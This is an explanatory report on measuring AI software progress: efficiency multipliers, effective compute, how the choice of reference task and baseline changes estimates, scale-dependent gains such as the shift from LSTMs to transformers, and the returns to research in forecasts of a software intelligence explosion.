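# Comparing software efficiency across AI paradigms when capabilities change in kind

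## Effective compute, efficiency multipliers and the returns to software research

AI developers can improve their systems by using more computation in training, or by finding algorithms, data and training techniques that get more out of the same computation. Gains of the second kind are called software progress, and researchers usually state them as a multiplier. If a new method reaches the same capability as an old one with a tenth of the computation, software has improved tenfold. Forecasters use these multipliers to estimate how soon a company could train a given system, and whether AI that does AI research would set off runaway progress.

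A multiplier like this requires a capability that both methods can reach. Whether one exists is often in doubt when the methods differ in kind, though rarely when they are two versions of much the same method.

### Training compute, loss and benchmarks

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used to train a model. Developers train large language models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes this as training a compressor, because a good predictor of text is also a good compressor of it.

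Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a loss of ln 4, about 1.39, and a perplexity of 4. Losses are comparable only when measured on the same text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes how OpenAI, for the record it published in November 2026, scored 13 of its models on one fixed set of its own code, which the models had not trained on.

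After pretraining, models go through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage, although this is where models learn to solve science problems and write code. A company can therefore make its models far better at science without changing their pretraining loss.

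Inference compute is the computation used to run a finished model. For most of the history of language models, it was little more than an operating expense. With models that reason at length before they answer, using more of it also increases capability.

Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a score. A benchmark can't rank models once they all get nearly full marks, so researchers have built scales meant to last longer. The research institute Epoch AI statistically combines many benchmarks into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with 166 points, two ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The evaluation group METR instead reports a time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that a model completes with 50% success.

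### The efficiency multiplier

Suppose a researcher takes one training method, runs it at many sizes, and plots the capability of each resulting model against its training compute, with compute on a logarithmic axis so that each step is a tenfold increase. The result is the method's compute-capability curve. Read the other way round, it gives T(c), the training compute the method needs to reach capability c. With an old method and a new one, the efficiency multiplier at c is

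m(c) = T_old(c) / T_new(c)

Many papers call this quantity the compute-equivalent gain. The target c is the reference task, and the old method is the baseline.

If a developer uses compute T to train a model with the new method and reaches capability c, then T_new(c) = T, so T_old(c) = m(c) × T. This product is the model's effective compute, the amount of compute needed to match it with the old method. An effective compute figure is meaningful only if the old method is specified, just as a constant-dollar figure needs a base year.

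In the 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho of Epoch AI illustrates the same idea with a graph in which a software innovation shifts the curve to the left, and the size of the shift is the efficiency gain. This assumes that the old and new curves are parallel, which Ho flags as an oversimplification. A small invented example shows how much the measured gain depends on that assumption.

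Suppose an old method scores 0 points at 10^20 FLOP and gains 10 points with every tenfold increase in compute. New method A reaches every score with a tenth of the compute the old method needs. New method B also scores 0 points at 10^20 FLOP but gains 15 points with every tenfold increase.

| Target score | Old method needs | A needs | Multiplier of A | B needs | Multiplier of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
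| 30 | 10^23 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 10 | 10^22 FLOP | 10 |
| 45 | 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 10 | 10^23 FLOP | 32 |
| 60 | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10 | 10^24 FLOP | 100 |

At a score of 30, A and B both have a multiplier of ten. Someone who measured only there and assumed the multiplier was constant would be off by a factor of ten for B at a score of 60. The logarithm of the multiplier, log m(c) = log T_old(c) − log T_new(c), is the horizontal distance between the two curves at height c. That distance is the same at every height only when one curve is a sideways copy of the other, whatever their shape. Otherwise, a multiplier should be stated with its target.

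Distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can also provide a real efficiency multiplier without a matching increase in effective compute. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho cites, kept 97% of the capabilities of Google's language model BERT for about 3% of BERT's training compute. That looks like a multiplier of thirty or more, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. But the gain does not extend beyond the larger model's capabilities. A company whose largest model took 10^25 FLOP to train cannot expect distillation to produce a model as good as one trained with thirty times as much compute, or 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

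### From AlexNet to current estimates

The method of holding performance fixed and counting compute came to AI from elsewhere in computer science, where people have long judged sorting algorithms by how many steps they take to sort a list. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) applied it to AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. Their target was AlexNet's accuracy on the ImageNet collection of photographs, where its five best guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time. For each later architecture, they counted only the compute used in training up to the point where it matched that accuracy. They calculated this by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images in one pass through the data (an epoch) and by the number of epochs needed to reach the target.

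EfficientNet, a 2019 design, matched AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less training compute. Efficiency therefore doubled every 16 months for seven years, while chip improvements under Moore's law gave an 11-fold gain over the same period. Most of the saving came from needing 22 times fewer epochs, while the compute per epoch only halved.

The 44-fold figure is less solid than it looks, as Hernandez and Brown acknowledge. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs and gained only 0.3 points in the other 28. If training had stopped at 62, the same calculation would have given 30. The result also depends on the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large a step training takes at each stage. Smoothing it often changed a model's measured efficiency by a factor of two to four while barely affecting its final accuracy. However, when Hernandez and Brown raised the target to the accuracy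 of ResNet-50, a stronger 2015 network, efficiency doubled every 17 months, almost the same pace as with the AlexNet target.

Hernandez and Brown then estimated the growth in effective compute between 2012 and 2018. The compute in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold, and efficiency at AlexNet's level had grown 25-fold (the 44-fold figure is for 2019), which multiply to a 7.5-million-fold growth in effective compute. Their definition compares the compute used to train 2018's models with the compute it would have taken to "'scale up' training of 2012 models until they got to current capability levels". Scaling up here means more compute, more parameters, the data needed to go with them "and some tuning, but nothing more clever than that". They first considered asking what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a huge budget, but dropped the idea because nobody could observe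 the answer.

Effective compute is defined by a counterfactual, the compute that 2012 methods would have needed to reach 2018 capabilities. The factor of 25 comes from the opposite comparison, 2018 methods at a 2012 capability. It also comes from image classification alone, while the largest training runs of 2018 included systems that played Go. Multiplying it by the growth in training compute gives effective compute as defined only if the efficiency gain stays the same up to 2018 capabilities and carries over from one task to another. Hernandez and Brown call this part of their work more speculative than the rest, and they thought 25 was probably too low. OpenAI, where both worked, compared the change to inflation in its summary of the study, because a unit of compute in 2012 was not equal to a unit in 2019, much as a dollar is not worth the same seven years later.

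Later estimates, which Ho collected in the Epoch AI essay, are mostly for language models and are higher. In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated pretraining progress at threefold a year, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 64. In 2025, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also estimated about threefold, Scher's median estimate was sixteenfold, and Ho and colleagues got sixfold with their main method and twentyfold with an alternative. Ho's best guess for all training, including reinforcement learning, is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

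Those intervals are very wide, and much of that width comes from how researchers produce the estimates. One approach picks a capability level, finds the models that reached it with less and less compute, and fits a line through them. Often only a handful of models qualify. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around five times less training compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone would give an improvement of 5^12, or some 240 million-fold, a year. The other approach fits a statistical model to compute, capability and date together, so its results depend on the model's assumptions, for instance that every company has equally good software at any given moment. Both approaches are less reliable because companies seldom disclose training compute and almost never disclose how much goes into reinforcement learning.

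Measuring efficiency at a fixed loss level gives a more modest estimate. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report that the training needed to match the pretraining loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. This measures the efficiency of reaching a 2019 target, and they note that a fuller account would also cover what models can do beyond prediction.

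### Returns to software research

Forecasters care so much about the rate of software progress because of a possible feedback loop. If AI systems could do all the work of AI research, better software would allow more or better AI researchers to run on the same chips, and they would improve the software further. In a software intelligence explosion, this loop makes progress accelerate while computing hardware stays roughly fixed. But improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which works against such an explosion.

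Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, measure the returns to software research with one parameter, r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. Software S therefore grows as R^r, where R is cumulative research input. Doubling R doubles software if r is 1 and quadruples it if r is 2.

Their toy model shows why 1 is the threshold. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, after which the same hardware runs two AI researchers. Suppose each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last: 2, then 6, then 18. The workforce only doubles each time, so the doublings take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling instead takes one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5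 months and a little over 1 month, and the total never passes 8 months, however many doublings there are. In reality, physical limits would end this. If the number of papers exactly doubles each time, every doubling takes 2 months and growth stays exponential.

Doubling software requires multiplying cumulative research by 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last. Because twice as many researchers do that work, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. Doublings therefore slow down when r is below 1 and speed up when r is above 1. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before. At r = 3, each takes 63% as long, so if the first doubling took a month, the next four would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

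Historical data on human research can be used to estimate r before any such automation happens. Cunningham and colleagues derive that, if progress is roughly steady, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. The numerator is the annual growth of the efficiency multiplier, so any uncertainty about which task the multiplier refers to carries over into r. Even modest uncertainty matters because existing estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, as Ho and Whitfill (2025) found in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

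The r in the feedback loop concerns how much research the AI systems can do. Eth and Davidson therefore count an improvement in capability as one doubling of software if it raises the systems' research output as much as running twice as many copies would, though they admit that this unit is murkier before AI systems do the research. The historical estimates mostly use the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance, which can fall by a different factor from the compute needed to run copies. If researchers find a way to get the same performance from a model half the size, it takes half as much compute to run but, by the usual rule that data and model size grow in step, only a quarter as much to train.

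The threshold r > 1 also simplifies the feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues multiply r by two other quantities, the response of research effort to AI capabilities and the response of capabilities to software efficiency, and ask whether the product exceeds 1. The simpler threshold therefore assumes that those two responses multiply to 1. Research also needs compute for experiments, and the loop weakens if that compute stays fixed.

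### What counts as a paradigm

A paradigm here is a family of training methods that share one basic recipe. A shift between paradigms changes the shape of the compute-capability curve or the set of tasks within reach. Models can gain new abilities without such a shift. GPT-3 was essentially a larger GPT-2, but it could translate and write working code, while GPT-2 mostly produced rambling text. OpenAI had moved far up nearly the same curve.

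Eth and Davidson separate efficiency improvements, which let a system do the same thing with less compute, from capability improvements, which let it do things its predecessors did not do or did badly. They acknowledge that the distinction is not sharp, since a developer can always use an efficiency gain to build a bigger model. They think capability improvements may well be the larger part of software progress. A multiplier measured at a fixed target captures only efficiency improvements.

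The first of two test cases is the shift from LSTMs to transformers. Until about 2017 the leading language systems used LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one token at a time and carry a running memory forward. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced that year, lets each token draw directly on the others. Both can learn by predicting text, so researchers can train each at several sizes and plot the same loss against compute. Hernandez and Brown reported that a transformer matched a 2014 LSTM system at English-to-French translation with 61 times less compute, while a larger transformer matched Google's stronger 2016 LSTM system, which had a higher score, with 9 times less. Both the baseline and the target score changed between these comparisons, so they cannot show how the gain depends on scale. Researchers later trained both designs across a range of compute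 and found that the gain grows with scale.

The other shift is from purely pretrained models to reasoning models, which developers train further with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length before answering. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was the first prominent one. The two kinds of model have less in common here. Pretraining loss doesn't measure the effect of the added training stage. A reasoning model's score also depends on inference compute, so training compute alone no longer measures the resources behind it. And because a reasoning model is built on an older model, its total training compute includes the compute used to train that model. Ho and Berg nonetheless put the gain from early reasoning models at roughly tenfold on benchmarks of hard science questions and competition mathematics. Epoch AI summarised their finding as an improvement as big as the transformer, at least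 on some benchmarks.

That comparison works because pretrained models could already answer some of those questions. Hernandez and Brown had considered cases where the older method has no such initial ability. They guessed that scaling up DQN, a 2013 method that learned to play Atari games, to the level of the Go program AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times more compute or worse. For brute-force search, an even older method, the calculation yields "an astronomical number that might not have much meaning". In such cases they advised looking at the whole curve. But if the curve levels off below the target, T_old(c) does not exist and the multiplier is undefined.

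## The reference task: what is held fixed when two methods are compared

Even when two methods can reach the same targets, researchers must choose which target to use for the comparison. They have used a score on one benchmark, the loss on a fixed text, an index built from many benchmarks, and the price of a given performance. The resulting efficiency multipliers can differ by a factor of ten or more, even within a single paradigm.

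### A score on one benchmark

A benchmark score is the most direct target because it measures something people want a model to do. But it only separates models within a certain range. On four-option questions, a model that guesses gets about 25%, and models above some level of ability all get nearly full marks. The score also doesn't reflect skills outside the test.

The choice of threshold within that range also matters. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) studied about a hundred image classifiers, and according to Epoch AI's summary, the measured pace of progress might vary by around a factor of ten between an easy threshold and a hard one. An early network can reach an easy threshold with somewhat more compute, so better algorithms seem to have contributed little. It might need an arbitrarily large amount of compute to reach a hard threshold, and then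 almost the whole gain counts as algorithmic. Hernandez and Brown's estimate for image classifiers barely changed when they raised the target, but their two targets came from 2012 and 2015 networks, which may be too close together for the effect to show.

Erdil and Besiroglu therefore did not use a single threshold. They fitted a statistical model to compute, data and performance together, and estimated that better algorithms halve the compute requirement every nine months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months.

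### Loss on a fixed text

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) took the same approach to language models, measuring performance by pretraining loss. Loss works well here because papers have reported it for years and it falls smoothly as models grow. It has no ceiling at 100%, but it has a floor, since no model can predict human writing perfectly, and improvements shrink as models approach that floor.

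They collected about 400 models scored on Wikipedia text or on the Penn Treebank, an older standard collection. For 231 of them they had all the information they needed. Their starting point was a known formula for how loss L falls with the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β

They then assumed that software progress makes parameters and data more effective each year. A model from year Y with N parameters, trained on D tokens, behaves as if it had N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) parameters and D × e^(b(Y − Y₀)) tokens, where Y₀ is a reference year and the fit determines a and b. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the efficiency of compute grows at the rate a + b, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2/(a + b) years. For 2012 to 2023, the estimated halving time was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3, which means efficiency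 grew a little under threefold a year.

In these equations a and b do not depend on the loss, so the multiplier is the same for every target. Ho and colleagues assumed this and could not tell from their data whether it is true. They also tried versions in which the exponents α and β change over time, so that the multiplier varies with the target, and those predicted held-out models almost as well.

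An appendix estimates progress without the formula. It takes a well-known model, finds later models with about the same loss, and fits a line through the training compute of the efficient ones. With Nvidia's Megatron-LM as the reference, compute halved every 14.9 months. With GPT-2 it halved every 5.9 months, and with DeepMind's Gopher every 6.9. These rates range from 1.7-fold to 4.1-fold per year. But Megatron-LM and GPT-2 are nearly the same target, since their bands of loss overlap, so most of the difference between their results probably comes from which few models happened to qualify.

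Extrapolation is also risky. Compounded from 2014 to 2023, the main estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain, but Ho and colleagues note that they never observed a gain of even 10,000-fold in their data. They had little chance of seeing one, because nobody in 2014 was training language models with enormous amounts of compute. Some improvements also work only at certain scales.

Loss depends on more than the learning algorithm. Models that read longer passages at once predict better, and Ho and colleagues roughly calculate that longer contexts lowered loss each year by 10% to 60% as much as algorithmic progress did. They estimate a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2 for the transformer, with an interval from 3.3 to 46, but tests on longer texts might have shown a bigger gain because transformers may handle long contexts better than older networks do. Loss also leaves out everything developers do after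 pretraining.

### When the training data changes too

Better training data is harder to account for when loss is the target. Ho and colleagues could not tell whether newer models needed fewer tokens because the algorithms used them better or because the tokens were better. An experiment can separate the two, but loss then stops working as a target because it depends on how closely the training data resembles the test text. A model trained on textbooks may know more than one trained on pages much like the test text and still predict that text worse.

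For their experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took an openly published model recipe and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025. A recipe includes the architecture, the optimizer (the rule that updates the model's weights), the learning-rate schedule and other settings. The recipes run from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo-2 in 2025. The 2019 text collection, OpenWebText, held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, collections such as UltraFineWeb drew on scrapes of the whole internet, and their makers used trained classifiers to pick out the text most likely to improve a model.

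They then trained new models on combinations of recipe and data, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 data and the reverse, at several scales up to 10^19 FLOP. Because the training data varied, they scored the models on OLMES instead of by loss. OLMES combines ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. Its scores are noisier than loss, so they trained several copies of the models from different random starting points.

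At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data were worth 12.0 times as much compute, and six years of better model recipes were worth 3.7 times as much. The gains were mostly independent, since a model that adds separate effects for recipe and data explains 88% of the variation in scores. If the two gains multiply, software improved about 44-fold over the period, or a little under twofold a year. That is slower than Ho and colleagues' rate, although the target here includes data gains that a loss target can miss.

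A different comparison gives a similar pace. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, discusses nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training nanochat cost $73, while training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, a 600-fold drop in seven years. The essay's guess is that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better data for 8, better learning algorithms for 5 and tuning to the particular hardware for 2.5. Without the hardware factor, the gain is 100-fold, which is again a little under twofold a year. This is weak support for Patel and Han's figure, because the split is a guess and dollars include savings that a FLOP count leaves out. The split also matches their view that data mattered more than learning algorithms.

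Patel and Han warn against concluding that model research was unimportant. Their largest runs used about a millionth of the compute of a frontier model in 2024. A small model has little capacity and gains a lot from carefully selected training text, whereas a large one may do better with more text, even if much of it is poor. Heavy filtering also leaves less text, so a large model has to go over it many times, which works worse than training on a bigger, messier collection. Much of model research, they argue, has gone into making very large runs possible by keeping training stable and fitting it into memory. Those problems hardly arise at 10^19 FLOP, so solving them gives almost no multiplier there.

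### An index built from many benchmarks

A comparison over many years can't stay with one benchmark. The first GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable. At the other end, OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 would probably both ace WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and benchmarks on one scale. They gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumed that

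score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. They fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and set WinoGrande's difficulty at zero. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 came out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same method to newer data, in different units.

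Such an index keeps working only as long as people keep adding harder benchmarks. It is least reliable at the top of its range, because when almost every model fails a new benchmark, the scores come only from the flat bottom of the curve, and the fit tends to overestimate how hard the benchmark is. The index also leaves out speed and price, and its single number misrepresents models with uneven skills. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several of them did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images.

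To estimate software progress, they related capability to training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is how much capability a given recipe gains from more compute, and b is the quality of the software. k was estimated from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation differ in size but share a recipe. The average estimate was 0.168. Given k, every other model's b can be calculated from its score and compute. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year.

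At a fixed amount of training compute, capability rises by about 0.3 units a year. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart, so at this rate software alone would take about three and a half years to close the gap. To get the same yearly rise from compute alone, a developer would need to multiply its training compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. Equivalently, the compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls by a factor of about six each year.

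Both estimates describe the same shift of a straight line, upward in one case and sideways in the other, but the sideways estimate is less steady because it requires dividing by k, which is small and uncertain, and then exponentiating. With k from Llama 2 (0.20), the compute needed for a fixed capability falls fourfold a year. With k from Llama 3.1 (0.12), it falls twentyfold, and Ho and colleagues don't know why that family differs. Across the families, the compute needed falls by a factor of 1 to 50 a year, while capability at fixed compute rises by 0.1 to 0.5 units a year. The upward estimate is steadier but harder to interpret, because few people know what a tenth of a unit means in practice. Both estimates assume that software changes b but not k.

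Ho and colleagues also tried the direct method, tracking the least compute that any model had used to reach a narrow band of capability. For models between 0.9 and 1.2 on the scale, that compute fell threefold a year. Between 1.2 and 1.5 it fell 400-fold a year, and between 2.0 and 2.3 only twofold. The median across ten bands was about tenfold a year. They consider this method unreliable, and it's hard to disagree, because nothing about AI suggests that progress should be a hundred times faster for one band than for the next.

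### The price of a given performance

Another approach is to fix a benchmark score and track the price of the cheapest model that reaches it, since people who use AI care what an answer costs. Price also falls when chips get cheaper or competition lowers margins, so it doesn't measure software progress alone. It reflects the cost of running a model directly but the cost of training only indirectly. The benchmark score also saturates, like any other.

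In 2025 Epoch AI tracked prices per million tokens on six benchmarks over three years and found that they fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the performance milestone. The rate varied widely even within one benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the price of matching GPT-4's 33% fell 40-fold a year, while the fitted price of matching GPT-4o's 53% fell roughly 900-fold a year. The faster figure comes from four models released within seven months, and Epoch AI cautions that the steepest drops are recent and may not last. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo fell only about 9-fold a year.

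A price per token also ignores how many tokens a model uses. Models that reason at length use far more tokens per answer, so the cost of an answer can fall much more slowly than the price per token. *The Price of Progress* (2025) accounts for this and estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year. It estimates that algorithms alone contribute about threefold a year, using only open models to limit the effect of competition and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. The paper also cites an estimate that the cost of a correct answer on two mathematics benchmarks fell 24.5-fold a year for MATH 500 and 3.2-fold a year for AIME 2024.

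Threefold a year is close to Ho and colleagues' 2024 figure for training, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the two rates have different causes, in which case the match is not confirmation. It attributes the fall in running costs mainly to distillation. As the largest models improve, so do the small, cheap models distilled from them, which can then reach scores that used to need a big model. This explanation is plausible, but the essay does not measure how much of the fall comes from distillation.

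### Catch-up and frontier efficiency

Distillation mostly helps developers match existing models, so this report separates catch-up efficiency from frontier efficiency. Catch-up efficiency is the reduction in compute needed to reach a capability that some earlier model already had. Frontier efficiency is the improvement in the best capabilities that better software allows for a given amount of compute.

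Catch-up is much easier to measure, since both models exist. It may also be faster, because followers can learn from a leader's outputs and already know that the goal is achievable. Measuring frontier efficiency in effective compute requires a comparison with a model trained with old methods and today's compute. Usually nobody has trained that model, so researchers must extrapolate from smaller ones.

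An analysis from December 2025 produced the best-known high estimate of catch-up. It combined Epoch AI's figures for training compute with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average over ten benchmarks, for models released between 2023 and 2025. For each of several index scores, it fitted a line through the models that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model. A weighted average of the slopes gave a 57-fold fall in compute per year, usually quoted as 60-fold, while the median slope gave 16-fold. The analysis's overall estimate was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

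As with the narrow bands in the Rosetta Stone paper, the slopes vary enormously between neighboring targets. The compute needed to score 45 fell about 30,000-fold a year, while the compute needed to score 50 fell about twofold. The first model to reach 45 was Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with much less, a larger improvement than a week of research could produce.

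One critic said that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model were driving the result, since their developers had made up for weaker algorithms with more compute. Removing those two models lowered the average from 57-fold to 44-fold but left the median at 16-fold. The critic withdrew the claim, but noted that this was a large change for two data points. Other objections are harder to test. Developers may tune newer models more closely to the benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data over time. Newer models also reason before answering, which raises their scores by using inference compute that the method doesn't count. In one comparison that the analysis used as a check, a newer Qwen model from Alibaba beat an older one despite using about a tenth of the training compute, but it cost more to run because it wrote many more tokens.

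The disagreement was smaller than it looked. The critic also thought threefold a year was too low for catch-up, and forecast a fall of about 13-fold over the following year at one particular score. Most of the dispute was about how much to trust the method and whether to average catching up with Grok together with catching up with OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

The main estimate in the Rosetta Stone paper, sixfold a year, is closer to a measure of frontier efficiency, because Ho and colleagues used models that were at the frontier when they came out and left out those they knew to be distilled. The estimate is lower than the catch-up estimates, as one would expect if followers have an advantage, but its range of 1 to 50 is too wide to show that the gap is real. Patel and Han's point about large runs is a reason to expect the opposite, because a technique that only makes bigger runs possible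 helps a lot at the frontier and not at all in catching up with a small model.

Forecasting models often use one rate of software progress both for reaching existing capabilities with less compute and for gaining new ones. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025) is an economic model in which the share of human work that AI can do depends on the effective compute of the largest training run. To justify a rate of software progress, it cites estimates from Hernandez and Brown, Erdil and Besiroglu, and Ho and colleagues (2024), and concludes that compute requirements halve roughly every year. Those estimates describe how much less compute was needed over time to reach a fixed level of performance, but in GATE such a rate helps determine when AI will take over work that no AI has done before. An appendix acknowledges that effective compute "does not distinguish" between reducing the compute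 needed for existing capabilities and adding new ones, and that progress may be faster at the first. If so, a rate measured on existing capabilities would make automation arrive too early in the model. GATE still uses effective compute because the concept is useful and AI companies plan with it.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, distinguishes efficiency from capability in his model of AI research. Efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of inference compute on tasks it can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. He takes efficiency growth from the fixed-task literature and capability growth from METR's time horizons, which have no fixed target because the tasks get longer as models improve. The fixed-task estimates are the weaker part of his data because they differ by an order of magnitude.

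## Efficiency gains that grow with scale, and the choice of baseline

Estimates disagree partly because researchers measure at different amounts of compute. A new method may save little compute in a small training run and a great deal in a large one, so estimates from small and large models can both be right even if they differ a hundredfold.

### Curves with different slopes

A scale-dependent improvement is a change whose efficiency multiplier grows with training compute. Method B in the earlier invented example had a multiplier of 10 at 10^22 FLOP and 100 at 10^24 FLOP.

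For language models the same thing shows up in the formula that researchers fit to pretraining loss L and training compute T:

L = E + K × T^(−α)

E is the floor that no model's loss can get below. K is a constant, and α, the scaling exponent, sets how fast the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows. If the old and new methods share the same E, the old method's compute requirement at any loss follows from the new method's, and the efficiency multiplier is

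m(T) = constant × T^(α_new/α_old − 1)

where T is the compute used with the new method. When the two exponents are equal, T drops out and one number describes the improvement at every scale. When the new method has the larger exponent, the multiplier keeps growing with T, and a single number describes the improvement only at one amount of compute.

### Testing the inventions one by one

The main experimental evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT. They investigated which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain implied by Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate.

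They began with ablations, experiments that put older components back into a modern model one at a time. The model was a tiny transformer with 3.6 million parameters, trained on web text. For each version, they tuned the learning rate and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every version could reach. Most of the savings were small. A newer activation function (the nonlinear step inside each layer) cut compute by a factor of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding word order cut it by 1.44. Learning-rate schedules made less than 5% difference. The two largest savings were each a factor of 1.87. One came from replacing SGD, an older optimizer, with AdamW. The other came from moving the step that keeps a layer's numbers in a stable range, so that it runs before the layer's main computations instead of after them.

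These savings did not multiply. If they had, the modern transformer would have been 3.43 times as efficient as a "retro" version that Gundlach and colleagues built with four of the older components, close to the original 2017 design. It was only 1.33 times as efficient. They compare the problem to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Ablations therefore tend to exaggerate each invention's contribution.

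The modern transformer needed 6.28 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3. Adding estimates from the literature for better data, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs brought the total gain to about 60-fold. Ho and colleagues' figure is more than 350 times that.

### Scaling up LSTMs and transformers

They explained the gap with a second set of experiments, in which they trained the modern transformer, the retro transformer and a one-layer LSTM at many sizes, with the same tuning effort for each. The two transformers had nearly identical scaling exponents, so the changes made since 2017, taken together, gave about the same saving at every scale tested. The LSTM had a smaller exponent, so the transformer's advantage over it grew with scale, from about 6-fold to 26-fold at a loss of 4.4.

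The modern transformer had an exponent of about 0.093 and an E of about 1.9. With those values, a transformer reaches a loss of 5.3 at about 10^15 FLOP and 4.4 at about 3 × 10^16 FLOP. The multiplier therefore grew roughly as T^0.42, or 2.6-fold for every tenfold increase in compute.

| Compute of the new method | Multiplier over an LSTM | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP | 6.28 | Measured |
| about 3 × 10^16 FLOP | 26 | Measured |
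| 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 6,930 | Extrapolated, with estimates from the literature |
| 2 × 10^23 FLOP | 21,400 | Extrapolated, with estimates from the literature |

The last row is for about seven million times as much compute as the second. Nobody has trained an LSTM anywhere near that scale, and the transformers in the study were also tiny. Gundlach and colleagues take 2 × 10^23 FLOP as the frontier in 2025. That is conservative, since Patel and Han put a frontier model in 2024 at around 10^25.

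An extrapolation this long depends heavily on the exponent. Continuing the T^0.42 trend from the first row to 2 × 10^23 FLOP gives a multiplier of about 19,000. If the exponent were a quarter smaller, the same calculation would give about 2,600. In a revised version of the paper, Gundlach and colleagues have already cut the published total at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP from 6,930 to 3,360, mainly because they halved the part due to the change from LSTMs to transformers.

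That change accounts for a factor of 846 in the 21,400-fold gain, and the scale-independent changes account for about 2.6. The remaining factor of nearly 10 also depends on scale. It comes from a change in how developers divide compute between the size of a model and the amount of text it is trained on. In 2020, an OpenAI team led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate.

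Gundlach and colleagues estimated the effect of this change by calculation rather than experiment. They assumed that DeepMind's formula for loss was correct and worked out how much compute each recipe would need to reach the same loss. By this calculation, the newer recipe's advantage is a factor of about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, which gives almost no reason to switch, but it grows to 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and more than 9 at 2 × 10^23.

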